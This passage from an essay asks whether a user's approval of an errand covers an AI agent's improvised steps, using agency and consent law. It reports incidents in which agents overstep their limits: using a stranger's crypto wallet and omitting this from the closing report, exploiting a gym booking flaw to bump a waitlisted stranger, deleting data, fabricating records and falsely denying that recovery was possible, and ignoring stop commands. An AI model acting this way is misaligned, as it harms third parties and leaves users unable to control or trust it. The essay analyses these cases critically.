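# Does Approving a Task Cover What an AI Agent Improvises Later?

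## What a user approves, and what the agent does next

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions on someone's behalf, whereas a chatbot only replies with text. The idea is old, but in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues attribute the recent excitement to progress in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. That progress persuaded developers that general-purpose agents were within reach. By 2026, private individuals could set up their own agents. Doing so takes a language model, access to tools such as web search, and a set of instructions, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* also lists email and credit cards among the tools.

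People give agents errands in a sentence or two, such as "book me a gym class" or "tidy my inbox." The request names a result but not how to reach it, so the agent chooses the steps, and some of them surprise the user. Which of those steps did the user approve by approving the errand? Agency law, the ethics of consent, the rules on automated transactions and the design of the products each support a different answer. The differences begin to matter when a step costs money or affects someone who never dealt with the agent.

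### How an agent arrives at its steps

A language model receives the user's sentence along with a list of tools, which are functions it can call to do things like search the web, open a mailbox, fill in a form or charge a card. The model outputs a request to use one of these tools, such as a fare search for Monday and Tuesday. A program around the model runs the search and adds the result to a running record. The model then produces its next request from the updated record. The cycle repeats, for five steps or five hundred, until the model produces a closing message or something outside the loop stops it.

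Unlike a conventional script, whose author wrote every step in advance, an agent chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. The computer scientist Silvio Savarese told Scientific American that being able to adapt and react to an environment is essential for an agent.

An incident at OpenAI in June 2026 shows how this happens, because the company could review the model's reasoning afterward. The task was to update a cryptocurrency trading application and deploy smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network whose tokens have no monetary value. According to Qazinform's *OpenAI agent used someone else's crypto wallet to deploy contracts*, the instructions let the model deploy new contracts if it found no suitable existing ones, but gave it no funded account to pay the network's fees. The model found no existing contracts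 it could use, and it failed to get tokens from the sites that hand out free ones for testing. It then searched for accounts whose recovery phrases developers had made public, checked 362 addresses, and found one with enough tokens. It derived the private key and paid the fees from that stranger's account. In its reasoning, the model considered whether this was ethical and judged it acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens were worthless. Its closing message did not mention using the account. OpenAI discovered this only on September 25, while reviewing older activity, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's agent ran out of crypto while completing a task*.

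Whoever wrote that task could have included a general rule against using other people's money. But nobody could have asked them about this particular account beforehand, because the idea of using one came up only after two other approaches had failed. If a free-token site had worked that day, the same model with the same instructions would have caused no incident.

A user's passing remark can change an agent's course, just as a dead end can. Dan Botero, head of engineering at the integration company Anon, suggested to an agent he was testing that it try for a government job. Axios reports that the agent needed money for a web domain, and that Botero advanced it on a virtual card with a limited budget and asked to be repaid. The agent then began looking for any kind of work, including jobs he had never told it to get, and was soon doing a trial copywriting assignment for a company that sells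 menopause supplements.

When the user approves a task, the goal and the agent's access exist, but the action path, the sequence of steps the agent will take, does not. The path depends partly on later events, such as a fare selling out or a stranger's reply, and partly on the model, whose output can vary between runs even when the facts are identical. The number of possible paths also grows quickly with each step. An agent choosing among only four options at each of ten steps would have 4¹⁰, or just over a million. Some products show the user a plan first, which helps, but the plan is a forecast the model makes before it sees any results.

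In larger systems, the user's words may not reach the program that acts on them. The programmer Simon Willison quotes one developer's description of a design in which a lead agent splits a request into subtasks and hands each to another agent, with an objective, guidance on tools and "clear task boundaries". The lead agent writes those boundaries, so a condition the user attached to the request reaches the other agents only if the lead agent includes it.

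The agent can stop and ask the user at every turn, but nothing in the loop requires it to. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes an example from a May 2026 discussion paper by a working group that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority convened. A woman tells her assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server with her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. According to its reasoning trail, the agent would normally check with her about something this serious, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

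### A trip to Lisbon

For example, a user connects an agent to email, calendar and a payment card, and writes, "Get me to the Lisbon conference by Tuesday evening for under €900." The agent accepts the task and then does the following.

1. It books a non-refundable flight and a train for €640.
2. It reads a one-time login code in the user's inbox to open an account with the airline.
3. A strike hits. The agent rebooks, which takes the total to €980.
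4. It emails the conference organizer and moves the user's talk.
5. It accepts a membership at €35 a month in order to get a fare.
6. It uses a fault in the booking site to take a seat that the site was holding for another passenger.

The user neither named any of these steps nor saw them in a plan, so all of them are improvised. They differ in what the agent used to take them, how close the user's words came to covering them, and whom the agent was dealing with.

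| Step | What the agent used | What the user had written on the point | Who else it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Non-refundable booking | Card | Destination, deadline, price limit; nothing on refunds | Airline, railway |
| 2. Login code | Inbox | Nothing on accounts or codes | Airline |
| 3. Rebooking at €980 | Card | "Under €900"; nothing on strikes | Carriers |
| 4. Moving the talk | Email, perhaps calendar | The conference, but not the talk | Organizer, other speakers |
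| 5. Membership | Card | Nothing on charges that continue after the trip | Seller of the membership |
| 6. The held seat | A fault in the site | Nothing | The other passenger |

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told PBS that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their original instructions do not explicitly outline. That is a fair warning, but people use agents so that they don't have to outline the actions. The user here gave only a destination and two limits, so Russell's description doesn't help sort the six steps.

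### Access, approval, authority, attribution

Arguments about cases like this go wrong when one person is discussing what the agent could do, another what the user agreed to, and a third who pays. This section uses four terms to separate these questions.

Technical access is whatever the connected accounts, passwords and permission settings let the agent do. It tends to cover more than the task requires. Someone who links a mailbox so that an agent can find a conference invitation also gives the agent access to login codes, doctor's letters and the bank's security alerts.

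Task approval is the user's agreement, at the start, that an agent may pursue a stated goal with stated access. In the Lisbon case, it consists of one sentence and three connections.

Authority is a term from agency law, the law about people who act for others. The person an agent acts for is the principal. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes, from the principal's words and conduct, that the principal wants done. Because conduct counts, this authority can extend beyond what the principal spelled out.

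Attribution is the legal rule that says whose act an automated system's output counts as, whether or not that person wanted it.

An agent's access can exceed what the user approved or fall short of it. In the Lisbon inbox, the agent had access to far more than the user had in mind. In the Sepolia case, OpenAI's staff had approved the deployment but supplied no money for it, and the model used somebody else's. Even when an agent spends the user's own money, whether the payment is attributed to the user is a separate question from whether anyone authorized it. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that under the United States' rules on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, the law presumes a transfer was authorized if the consumer handed over the credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. A payment can therefore count as the user's in a dispute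 with the bank while the user and the company behind the agent still argue over whether anyone had authorized it.

An agent's actions are not always attributed to the user. An AI agent is not a legal person, so its actions are attributed to some human or company. The Business Times lists the candidates: the firm that built the model, the one that built the tools, the platform, the cloud host, the business that deployed the agent and the person who gave it the task.

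Kida Chung-Ta Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, adds a reason why the terms get confused in practice. Users describe a task in ordinary language, while the software defines what the agent may do one operation at a time, as commands it may run or systems it may touch. Harm shows up in the outcomes, and in Huang's illustration, a log could contain forty-seven approvals from the user without showing what they led to. A permission prompt is about operations, but a user thinking about the task may well answer as if it were about the task.

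### Six reported cases

Matt Robb, a tech reviewer, seems to have given Meta's AI agent Muse more permission than he intended. By his account, in September 2026 Muse accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard he was selling and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb had thought Muse would still bring him offers to approve, but he later realized he had set the permission to "Always". The Indian newspaper Mint, which reported the case, says Meta denied any breach of its privacy controls and said it would make the prompt clearer. Earlier that month, Meta had announced that Muse needs permission for sensitive actions, such as sending email and making purchases. Only Robb knows what he believed when he chose the setting, but Meta's promise to clarify the prompt lends his account some support. Muse plainly had access, but it improvised when it closed the deal and shared the address without checking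 with him.

Instinct, a private-access assistant that people text to manage their inboxes, schedules and travel, drew a similar complaint over a much smaller matter. Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of Moxxie Ventures, reported that it sent an email from her connected account without checking with her first. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*, which rests on her report, records that the message was innocuous but that the episode broke her trust. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* mentions a user with the same experience, quite possibly Stanton, so the article should not count as a second case. Step 4 in the Lisbon trip is the same kind of departure, with more at stake because an organizer would act on the email.

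Instinct is also relevant to step 2. Captain Compliance, a privacy-compliance vendor, tells companies to find out before any employee connects such a product whether the agent can read one-time passwords and security mail, and whether anything logs that access. It also tells them to check whether sending, paying and booking each need explicit confirmation. The question about codes is legitimate, even though the vendor has an interest in raising such worries. A one-time code is meant to prove that the account holder is present, but an agent with access to the inbox can supply the code while the account holder is asleep.

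One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco start-up, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent ran on Tasklet, a platform from the company Shortwave. While he slept, it searched for people with links to the event, texted them, and, after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, secured a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). When Heyneman told the organizers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him, and he ended up spending nearly €4,000 just to attend. The Star's *AI agents* (2026) reprints the New York Times story.

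The article states that the agent went against his original instructions but does not quote them. He may have set a spending limit, as the Lisbon user did, or he may have asked for a speaking slot without thinking about money. In the first case, the agent would have broken a stated limit. In the second, it would have made a spending decision his instructions didn't address. Other people were at least involved in his bill and the organizers' reaction. Andrew Lee, Shortwave's founder, told CBS News that his company does not recommend agents for shopping yet and that he prefers to control where his own money goes.

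In the gym case, a stranger lost a place on a waitlist. Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, used OpenClaw, open-source agent software, with Anthropic's model Claude to book classes that filled up quickly. Bird described the episode in a blog post earlier in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), and it became international news after the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) reported it on August 10. The agent found a weakness in the gym's booking software that let it reserve places well before booking opened. Bird was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked about moving up. The agent found that the software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this on a real person. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* gives the agent's message as "I tested this with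 the person in waitlist position #1". Bird moved from fourth to third. He told the agent to put the other person back, but it could not.

The retellings disagree about what Bird asked for. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up the list, while NDTV reports that he asked whether it was possible. If it was a question, the agent had no task to carry out yet, and an answer would have been enough. The accounts also differ on the agent's first departure: Tom's Hardware writes that it offered him the early bookings, while Axios writes that it made them. Bonk (2026) kept "reportedly" in the title *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, which seems right, because nearly everything comes from Bird and the messages he received. The booking-software company told the ABC that it did not discuss specific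 security matters. The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-security agency, issued a notice the next day, but ASD (2026) took the facts from the ABC's report. The notice is still careful in describing the removal as achieving what the user had requested, in a way he had not explicitly approved and the agent could not reverse.

In TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, the writer responded by adding a line to every prompt telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user, exploit no vulnerabilities, leave other people's bookings alone and ask before doing anything irreversible. Bird had not written such a line, and few people booking a gym class would think to.

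Jason Lemkin, a Silicon Valley investor, did write down his limits. In July 2025 he spent several days building a software prototype on top of a contacts database with a coding agent from the company Replit, and he put key constraints in capital letters. Huang, citing Fortune, recounts that the agent performed well enough for eight days. On the ninth it deleted 1,206 records of executives and fabricated about four thousand fake user records to cover the damage. When Lemkin asked whether the data could be recovered, the agent wrongly said no. Lemkin had asked for help building something. The agent improvised the deletion, the fake records and the wrong answer, and the last two weren't even a means to the goal he had set.

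Written limits failed in another way for Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta. She had asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. Huang writes that the agent's memory system dropped the instruction. The agent began deleting messages, thousands of them according to the New York Times text in The Star. Yue sent stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she shut the process down by hand.

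## View one: approval covers what the task reasonably requires

Agency law, which developed partly around the question of what an errand includes, treats someone who approves a task as also approving the ordinary steps needed to finish it, including steps they never thought of. If the same is true for AI agents, most improvised steps need no second approval, because the original approval, reasonably interpreted, already covers them.

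The argument for this view is mostly practical. Saylor Academy's *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, an open textbook, explains that nobody could use an agent efficiently if agents had only the powers their principals spelled out, because the instructions would take too long to write and outsiders would hesitate to deal with the agent. A very literal reading of an approval can also go against what the user wanted. If someone writes "get me to the Lisbon conference" and the agent stops at the airline's cookie banner, it has not respected their wishes.

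### The test for steps nobody mentioned

American courts take much of their agency law from the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes and revises. The Restatements are not statutes, and the law differs between states, but judges rely on them heavily. Section 2.01 of the current version, the Third, sets out the test for actual authority, which depends on the agent's reasonable belief at the moment it acts (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006).

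Under section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024), an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, and to take steps "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them when it decides how to act. Lawyers call the part the principal spelled out express authority and the rest implied authority. In the casebook's example, someone whose job is to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's account, even if nobody mentioned it, but not a gaming system.

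The rule covers "incidental" steps as well as "necessary" ones, so a step can fall within the task even if the agent could have managed without it. An auctioneer may accept bids for the seller because that is how auctions work. In an example from Rasmusen (2004), a department store's general manager hires clerks, and the contracts bind the store even if nobody told the manager to hire.

Under § 2.02, if the principal's words are unclear but the agent knows what the principal means by them, that meaning governs, even if it would seem odd to a stranger. Otherwise, the agent must read the words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, the circumstances it has notice of and its duty of loyalty to the principal. A human travel agent knows what the customer mentions on the phone, but an AI agent with access to a mailbox may have notice of years of correspondence. If an email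 in the Lisbon user's inbox reads "I never fly through Frankfurt again", a reasonable reading of the errand has to take it into account. Broad access therefore gives the agent more facts to respect as well as more things it can do.

The Second Restatement, from 1958, explicitly ties an agent's authority to the time it acts. Under § 33, an agent may do, and may do only, "what it is reasonable for him to infer that the principal desires", given the principal's words and the facts the agent knows or should know at that time. The same words can therefore cover different actions as the facts change. The rule suits an AI agent whose steps are not yet determined when the user approves the task.

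Authority can also shrink as the facts change. Under § 3.09 of the Third Restatement, it ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the organizers cancel the Lisbon conference on Sunday, the agent no longer has authority to buy a ticket on Monday, even though the user's instruction is still in its record.

*AI Agents and the Law*, a 2025 conference paper by Riedl and Desai, a computer scientist and a law scholar at Georgia Tech, gives the example of a principal who asks an agent to send a document by overnight mail. If the principal names no carrier, the agent may choose one. Suppose the principal also sets a $100 limit and requires delivery by 10 a.m., and UPS costs $95 while the U.S. Postal Service costs $75. Riedl and Desai think a court would probably accept the choice of UPS, even though it costs more, because the postal service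 had been having problems and the price was still under the limit. If the agent instead spends $150 and a court finds that the overspending was outside its authority, the agent owes the principal the extra $50.

The example is easy because the user stated limits. Riedl and Desai also mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees, and they note that during a bird flu outbreak an agent can face a choice between paying a high price and not buying a staple at all. "Buy eggs at the best cost" is a fair guess at what the user implied, but it doesn't settle whether $31.43 is too much. The test allows a range of defensible choices here, and two sensible people could disagree about the limits of that range.

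A principal who gives a vague instruction can be bound by the agent's reading of it. In *Majeed v. Weiss* (1921), a case from Ceylon, a principal telegraphed his agent to get a seller to renew an expired offer. The agent thought he was also meant to accept the renewed offer, and did so. The court held the principal to the contract because the telegram allowed two readings and the agent had fairly and honestly acted on one of them. Applied unchanged to one-sentence prompts, this rule would be hard on users, who write casually and expect the software to handle it. The rule also dates from a time when principals and agents communicated by telegraph. If an AI agent can ask in a few seconds what the user meant, it's harder to call a guess fair.

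### Where implied authority stops

In one of the Restatement's illustrations, Pat, a photographer, authorizes Anne, a business manager, to endorse and deposit checks from publishers. From what Pat has told her, Anne understands that she may not make other agreements on Pat's behalf. A magazine publisher sends a check with "Endorsement constitutes a release of all claims" printed on the back, and Anne endorses and deposits it. Depositing the check was her job, but releasing Pat's claims was beyond her actual authority.

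Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) describes a 2018 decision, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, that raised the same problem. An attorney who handled a client's tax and estate planning signed a hospital admission form that included an arbitration agreement, which gives up the right to take a dispute to court. The court held that he had no authority to sign that agreement. The casebook also gives a hypothetical in which Adam may sign a contract to buy rare gaming books for Paul, but not one whose small print sends Paul's unrelated claims against the seller to arbitration.

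The commentary to § 2.02 explains these results by the act's consequences for the principal. The more serious they are, and the further they go beyond the task, the less reasonable it is to assume that the principal wanted the act without having mentioned it. AI agents will often face this problem because online purchases come with terms, and clicking to buy a ticket may also mean agreeing to a subscription, a waiver or marketing.

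Another reason crimes and wrongs against other people fall outside implied authority is that the principal had no right to commit them either. Riedl and Desai write, "The principal's authority never supersedes the law." An agent's duty under § 8.09 to follow the principal's instructions covers only lawful ones. A human agent who defrauds or injures someone is personally liable to the victim, even if the principal ordered it.

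Section 8.09 also requires an agent to act only within its actual authority. An agent who oversteps breaches a duty to the principal even if the principal gets a good deal. An outsider may still be able to hold the principal to the deal if the principal's own conduct made the agent look authorized, which lawyers call apparent authority. That rule protects the outsider and doesn't mean the principal approved the deal.

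Under § 8.11, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the agent's work. Implied authority depends on this duty because a principal who leaves the details to an agent can correct a bad guess only after hearing about it. A human agent who did what OpenAI's model did in the Sepolia case would have committed two breaches, one by using the stranger's account and one by leaving it out of the closing message.

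The duty of loyalty limits the agent's choices even among steps the principal would accept. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450 and buys at $450, because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. Both prices are under $500, so checking only the user's limit would miss the problem. Under § 8.06, a human agent can get the principal's consent to such an arrangement, but must first disclose every material fact, and the consent must concern a particular transaction or a type of transaction expected in the ordinary course of the work. A general line in the terms of service would probably not meet these requirements.

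Delegating work does not widen anyone's authority. Under § 3.15, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so, and it is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If a lead agent omits the €900 limit when it briefs the agent that buys tickets, the buying agent may act reasonably on its instructions, but the user has still approved only €900.

### Emergencies

Sometimes an agent faces a situation its instructions don't cover, and waiting would ruin what the principal cares about. Under § 47 of both the first and Second Restatements, the agent may then do what it reasonably believes necessary to prevent a substantial loss to the interests in its charge, provided the situation was unforeseen and contacting the principal is impracticable. The rule applies "unless otherwise agreed", so a principal can exclude or expand it in advance.

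In *De Pasquale v. Societa De M. S. Maria* (1934), the Supreme Court of Rhode Island applied the section to a quarrel inside a benefit society. The president sued four other officers in the society's name, and a court order kept the four from calling a meeting. They hired a lawyer without a vote of the members, and the society then refused to pay his $225 fee. The court found that the officers had implied authority to hire him because the society could take no formal action at the time.

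The obstacle to communicating with the principal can be modest. In an 1888 case before the Supreme Court of Missouri, a man had gone to fetch a particular physician, Dr. McCowen, for the principal's sick wife and could not get him. He could either ride fourteen miles back for new instructions or find another doctor, and the court treated this as an emergency that justified finding another doctor.

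Some versions of the rule let an agent disobey an explicit instruction. An old contracts treatise, reproduced in Chest of Books' *Extent Of Agent's Authority*, says an agent told to sell at a certain price may accept less if the goods are perishable and a sale is the only way to avoid a greater loss. Otherwise, the limit holds. In an 1880 South African case, a firm told its brokers to sell no more than 1,000 sacks of meal, for at least 27 shillings each. They sold 1,500 sacks at 26 shillings and sixpence, and the court let the firm refuse the sale. Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) makes the exception statutory, allowing an agent to disobey when doing so is clearly in the principal's interest and there is "insufficient time to communicate with the principal."

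English law reaches similar results through a separate doctrine, agency of necessity. Vollans explains in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* that other legal systems instead extend implied authority in an emergency. The English doctrine began with ships' masters in foreign ports who had run out of money and could not reach the owners. It operates without the principal's knowledge or will, so a court that applies it is not claiming that the owner approved anything, even by implication. Judges have kept it narrow for that reason, and Vollans quotes Lord Justice Bowen's principle from 1886 that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs."

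The case closest to the Lisbon trip is *B. Springer v. Great Western Railway Company*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1920 and usually cited from the 1921 law reports. A railway company had agreed to bring a load of tomatoes from the Channel Islands to London. According to the summary in LawTeacher's *Agency by Necessity Law*, bad weather held the ship for three days, and when it reached Weymouth the company's workers were on strike, so casual laborers unloaded it two days later. By then some of the tomatoes were going bad, and the company sold them on the spot. The judges accepted neither the strike nor the rot as an excuse and held the company liable for damages, because it could have asked the owner for instructions when the ship arrived but did not.

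In most cases, an AI agent seems to have very little emergency authority because it can easily message its user. The Restatement, the Montana statute and the conditions for the English doctrine listed in *Authority and Necessity in the Law of Agency* all make this authority depend on how hard it is to reach the principal.

But the user may not answer a message in time. In the Singapore working group's example, the woman was asleep when the agent hacked the server, and the agent hadn't tried to reach her. A railway that had telegraphed the tomatoes' owner and heard nothing for a day would have had a much better defense. The defense depends on whether the user is likely to answer before the loss occurs, and an agent can't know that without trying to reach them.

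An unanswered message does not create an emergency. Vollans concludes that the main obstacle to using the English doctrine today is the strict test of necessity, more than better communication. A full fitness class is disappointing, but it is hardly a substantial loss to interests in the agent's charge. In *Prager v. Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock* (1924), the agent held furs that were rising in value for a buyer who was willing to wait. The court found that selling them was not necessary and that the agent had not acted in good faith.

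Unlike a human agent, a software agent may be unable to reach its user because of how the company behind it built the product. If the company left out any way to interrupt the user, a mechanical reading of § 47 would give its agent more emergency power than a competitor's agent that can ask. Impracticability should depend on circumstances, such as a user being in surgery or on a flight without a connection, and not on a missing feature.

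### Approval after the fact

A principal can also approve an unauthorized act after it has happened. This is called ratification, and it gives the act the same effect as if the principal had authorized it from the start. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Ratification*, written for federal courts in the western United States, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the act by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events.

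A principal can ratify a contract by conduct. In the Ceylon case, *Majeed v. Weiss et al*, the principal had also rejected a contract to buy goods because his agent had no authority to make it. The seller insisted on the contract, and the agent took delivery of part of the goods and shipped them. The court held that the principal ratified the contract when he then dealt with the goods and accounted for them to the seller at the contract price. In *A. V. Wills & Sons v. Irby* (1923), an Arkansas case, by contrast, a foreman hired an undertaker after an accident killed a worker. The court held that a foreman's emergency power to get help for an injured worker did not extend to hiring an undertaker, and that the evidence didn't show the employer had later approved it.

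Ratification appeals to users of AI agents because the agent can work overnight and the user can decide in the morning whether to accept the results. But it depends on what the user knows, and users usually learn what happened from the agent's own summary. Nobody at OpenAI could have ratified the use of the stranger's account by reading a closing message that didn't mention it. The user may also have no good option left by then. Someone who wakes up to a non-refundable ticket at a price they would have refused may fly anyway because they would otherwise pay for nothing, and a court could treat taking the flight as approval.

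Ratifying an act presupposes that the agent had no authority for it. If a user accepts nine out of ten unexpected actions afterward, the agent has at most better evidence of what that user will want next time, not proof that the original request covered those actions.

### What the user would prohibit if asked

Anthropic has built a similar idea into the training of its Claude models, which uses *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the values and behavior the company wants from Claude. Anthropic borrows the word "principals" for those whose instructions count, who are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and end users. It wants Claude's help to reflect care for people's deeper interests and intentions, and it rejects "naive instruction-following". For an action that a person has not addressed, one of its tests is whether the principals would prohibit it if asked.

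Anthropic's reasons resemble the case for implied authority. Rules often don't cover a situation that comes up, and good judgment can adapt to it. The company concedes that relying on judgment makes behavior somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate, and it prefers firm rules where mistakes would be severe. It also wants its models to generally put safety and ethics ahead of helping users, much as agency law puts other people's rights ahead of the principal's instructions.

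Still, "the user would not have prohibited it" differs from "the user approved it". Approval is an event in which someone was asked, or wrote a sentence, and could have answered otherwise. Implied authority remains tied to that event, because the agent is working out what the user's actual words and conduct already covered. Hypothetical approval is only a prediction of how the user would have answered a question that nobody asked, and the user can have good reason to complain even if the prediction is correct. Suppose the Lisbon user would have reluctantly agreed to a €980 fare. An agent that books without asking has predicted correctly, but it has also denied the user a chance to consider alternatives, when they might have thought of the night bus or decided to give the talk by video.

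A test of what the user would prohibit is looser still, because people have no view on many steps. The Lisbon user might never have thought about whether an agent may open accounts in their name. If asked without warning, they might neither approve nor prohibit it, so the test would allow it.

Agency law limits when an agent may act on a prediction of what the principal wants. The agent may infer the principal's wishes about the ordinary means of carrying out a task and proceed without asking. A correct guess does not justify a step that contradicts an instruction, because the agent has a duty under § 8.09 to comply. The emergency rules let the agent act on a guess only when it can't get an answer in time. A company that adopted the hypothetical test for its product could apply the same limit, using predictions to fill gaps in a request but not to override anything in it.

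Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior may not always match the document, and Bird's gym agent ran on Claude.

### Is software an agent at all?

The main objection is that none of this law applies to software. Under the Third Restatement, agency is a relationship between persons, and the agent must agree to act for the principal. Section 1.04 defines a person as an individual, an organization or another entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and owe obligations, and its commentary classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On this account, an AI agent that books the wrong flight is legally like a thermostat that overheats a house, so the question of whether it exceeded its authority does not arise.

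Cheong and co-authors develop the objection in *Agents Aren't Agents*. They argue that AI systems are not legal actors and cannot make agreements, own property or lose a license. Developers can program a system to behave dutifully, but that does not place it under a duty. Human agents follow instructions partly because they could lose money, reputation or liberty, and the threat of liability has no such effect on a model. An AI agent also serves more than one principal. The company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the developer of the product and the user all shape its behavior, and for safety and security reasons the developer's instructions override the user's.

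The resulting legal roles can be counterintuitive. If a traveler uses an airline's own AI agent to book a flight under $300, Cheong and co-authors would at best class the traveler as a third party, though the software seems to be working for them. They also imagine LitAI, a literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch authors' books to publishers. The only arrangement they find plausible there is for the company to be the author's legal agent and take full responsibility for what its software does. They worry that the word "agent" leads ordinary users to rely on a loyalty that nobody owes them.

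The objection seems correct as a statement of current law. An AI agent has no actual authority in the legal sense, and a lawyer would have little success pleading § 2.02 on behalf of a program. Riedl and Desai warn against treating software agents as equivalent to human ones, but ask whether agency law can at least guide good practice when software takes the human agent's place. The central part of § 2.02 can, because working out what a reasonable person would take the user's sentence to cover, given everything in the agent's record, does not require the agent to be a legal person. A developer can use that standard when writing the agent's instructions, a tester can use it to grade transcripts, and a court could use it to decide whether the company behind the agent delivered what it promised.

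The law allows human agents wide discretion partly because they answer for how they use it. An agent who spends $150 on overnight mail may have to pay the extra $50, which makes it safer for the principal to leave the choice of carrier open. Software that overspends loses nothing. Who pays instead depends on the rules of attribution and the contract, and the user may be out of pocket in the meantime. A request to software can still be interpreted, but it should probably cover somewhat less than the same request to a human agent, unless a company has agreed to answer for the result as a human agent would.

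We can also learn little from the standard about how well agents recognize the limits of a request, which is a separate question from whether those limits exist. Riedl and Desai expected in 2025 that as developers trained models to behave acceptably, an agent with a harmless goal would become increasingly unlikely to adopt a plan that overtly harms someone. Bird's goal, a gym class, was harmless in this sense.

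### The six Lisbon steps under this view

The non-refundable €640 booking (step 1) is the easiest to defend. The user asked to be in Lisbon by a certain time and under a certain price, which required buying tickets. Cheap fares are often non-refundable, and the user didn't ask for flexibility even though the limit left €260 to spare. The answer would change if the agent had reason to think the trip was uncertain, such as an email from the organizer warning that Tuesday's sessions might move online. A reasonable person who had read that email would pay a little more for a refundable fare, or ask the user first.

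Using the login code (step 2) is a closer case, but it probably falls within the task if the airline sells the fare only to account holders. Opening an account is then as incidental as buying gasoline, and the code was sent for an account that the agent was opening for the user. The argument is weaker if the site offered a guest checkout, because the agent would have gone into the user's security messages only for convenience. Either way, the request doesn't cover unrelated codes, such as a bank code that arrives in the same inbox.

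The rebooking at €980 (step 3) exceeded the user's express limit by €80. The user may not have foreseen the strike, but they did set a limit on the price, and the emergency rules require the agent to try to reach them. *Springer* is a very close match and also involved a strike. If the user could answer in time, the approval doesn't cover the rebooking, even though many users would have agreed to pay the extra €80. If the user was on a plane and the last seats were selling, the Montana rule or the old exception for perishable goods might justify the booking, provided that missing the conference counts as a serious enough loss. The agent should then choose the least binding option available, such as a fare the user can cancel, and report at once.

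Moving the talk (step 4) goes beyond the errand, because the user asked only for transport to the conference. Even if the new train arrives after the original slot, the speaker should choose how to handle that, for example by presenting over video or having a colleague read the paper. The duty to inform gives the agent a reason to tell the user about the conflict, but no reason to write to the organizer.

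The membership at €35 a month (step 5) resembles the photographer's check. Buying the fare was part of the job, but this fare came with an obligation that outlasts the trip, and a year's membership costs €420. Even without the strike, the eighth monthly payment would have pushed the total past €900. If the agent had joined, taken the discount, cancelled the same day at a net saving and told the user, it would have a better argument that the membership was only a means to a cheaper ticket.

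Taking the seat that the site was holding for another passenger (step 6) is outside the approval on any reading, whatever the user would have preferred. Some travelers, asked late on Monday night, would have told the agent to go ahead, but their agreement would not have covered the step because the seat wasn't theirs to give away. Nor can the user fix this by ratifying the step afterwards. Ratification could make the ticket purchase the user's own, but the other passenger would still have a complaint, and the user would become one of the people who have to answer it.

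## View two: approval covers only what the user agreed to, or something close to it

Agency law lets an agent infer the steps that a principal wants. The law of consent gives more protection to the person who gave approval. It applies to acts that would wrong someone without their permission, such as touching their body or entering their house. If approving an errand works like giving consent, the approval covers a step that helps with the errand only if the user agreed to that step or to something very much like it.

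Under § 892A of the American Law Institute's Second Restatement of Torts, consent must be to "the particular conduct, or to substantially the same conduct". A person can restrict consent by time, place or in other ways, and the consent doesn't cover anything beyond those limits. This applies even when the extra conduct is helpful. If you give a neighbor permission to trim your hedge and they also replace your rotten fence, you haven't consented to the fence replacement.

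The law protects property in the same way as the body. Permission to enter land for one purpose doesn't cover entering it for an entirely different one, which matters for software that works in people's mailboxes and bank accounts. The American Law Institute's third *Restatement of the Law, Torts* describes consent as a power to let others cross the boundaries of one's private domain. The Institute also finds "implied consent" problematic because courts use the term for several different things. Often it means that a person was willing but didn't say so, which is different from a court deciding that willingness didn't matter.

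Surgery has tested this rule harder than almost any other activity. A surgeon, like an AI agent, often learns what the job involves only after starting it, when the patient is unconscious and can't agree to anything new.

### Four operations

A woman in St. Paul, Minnesota, agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon examined her left ear thoroughly for the first time, found it in worse condition, and operated on it instead. He did so skillfully, but she sued, claiming that the operation had greatly impaired her hearing. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), Justice Brown compared consent to a contract. A patient who weighs the risks of a particular operation authorizes the surgeon "to the extent of the consent given, but no further."

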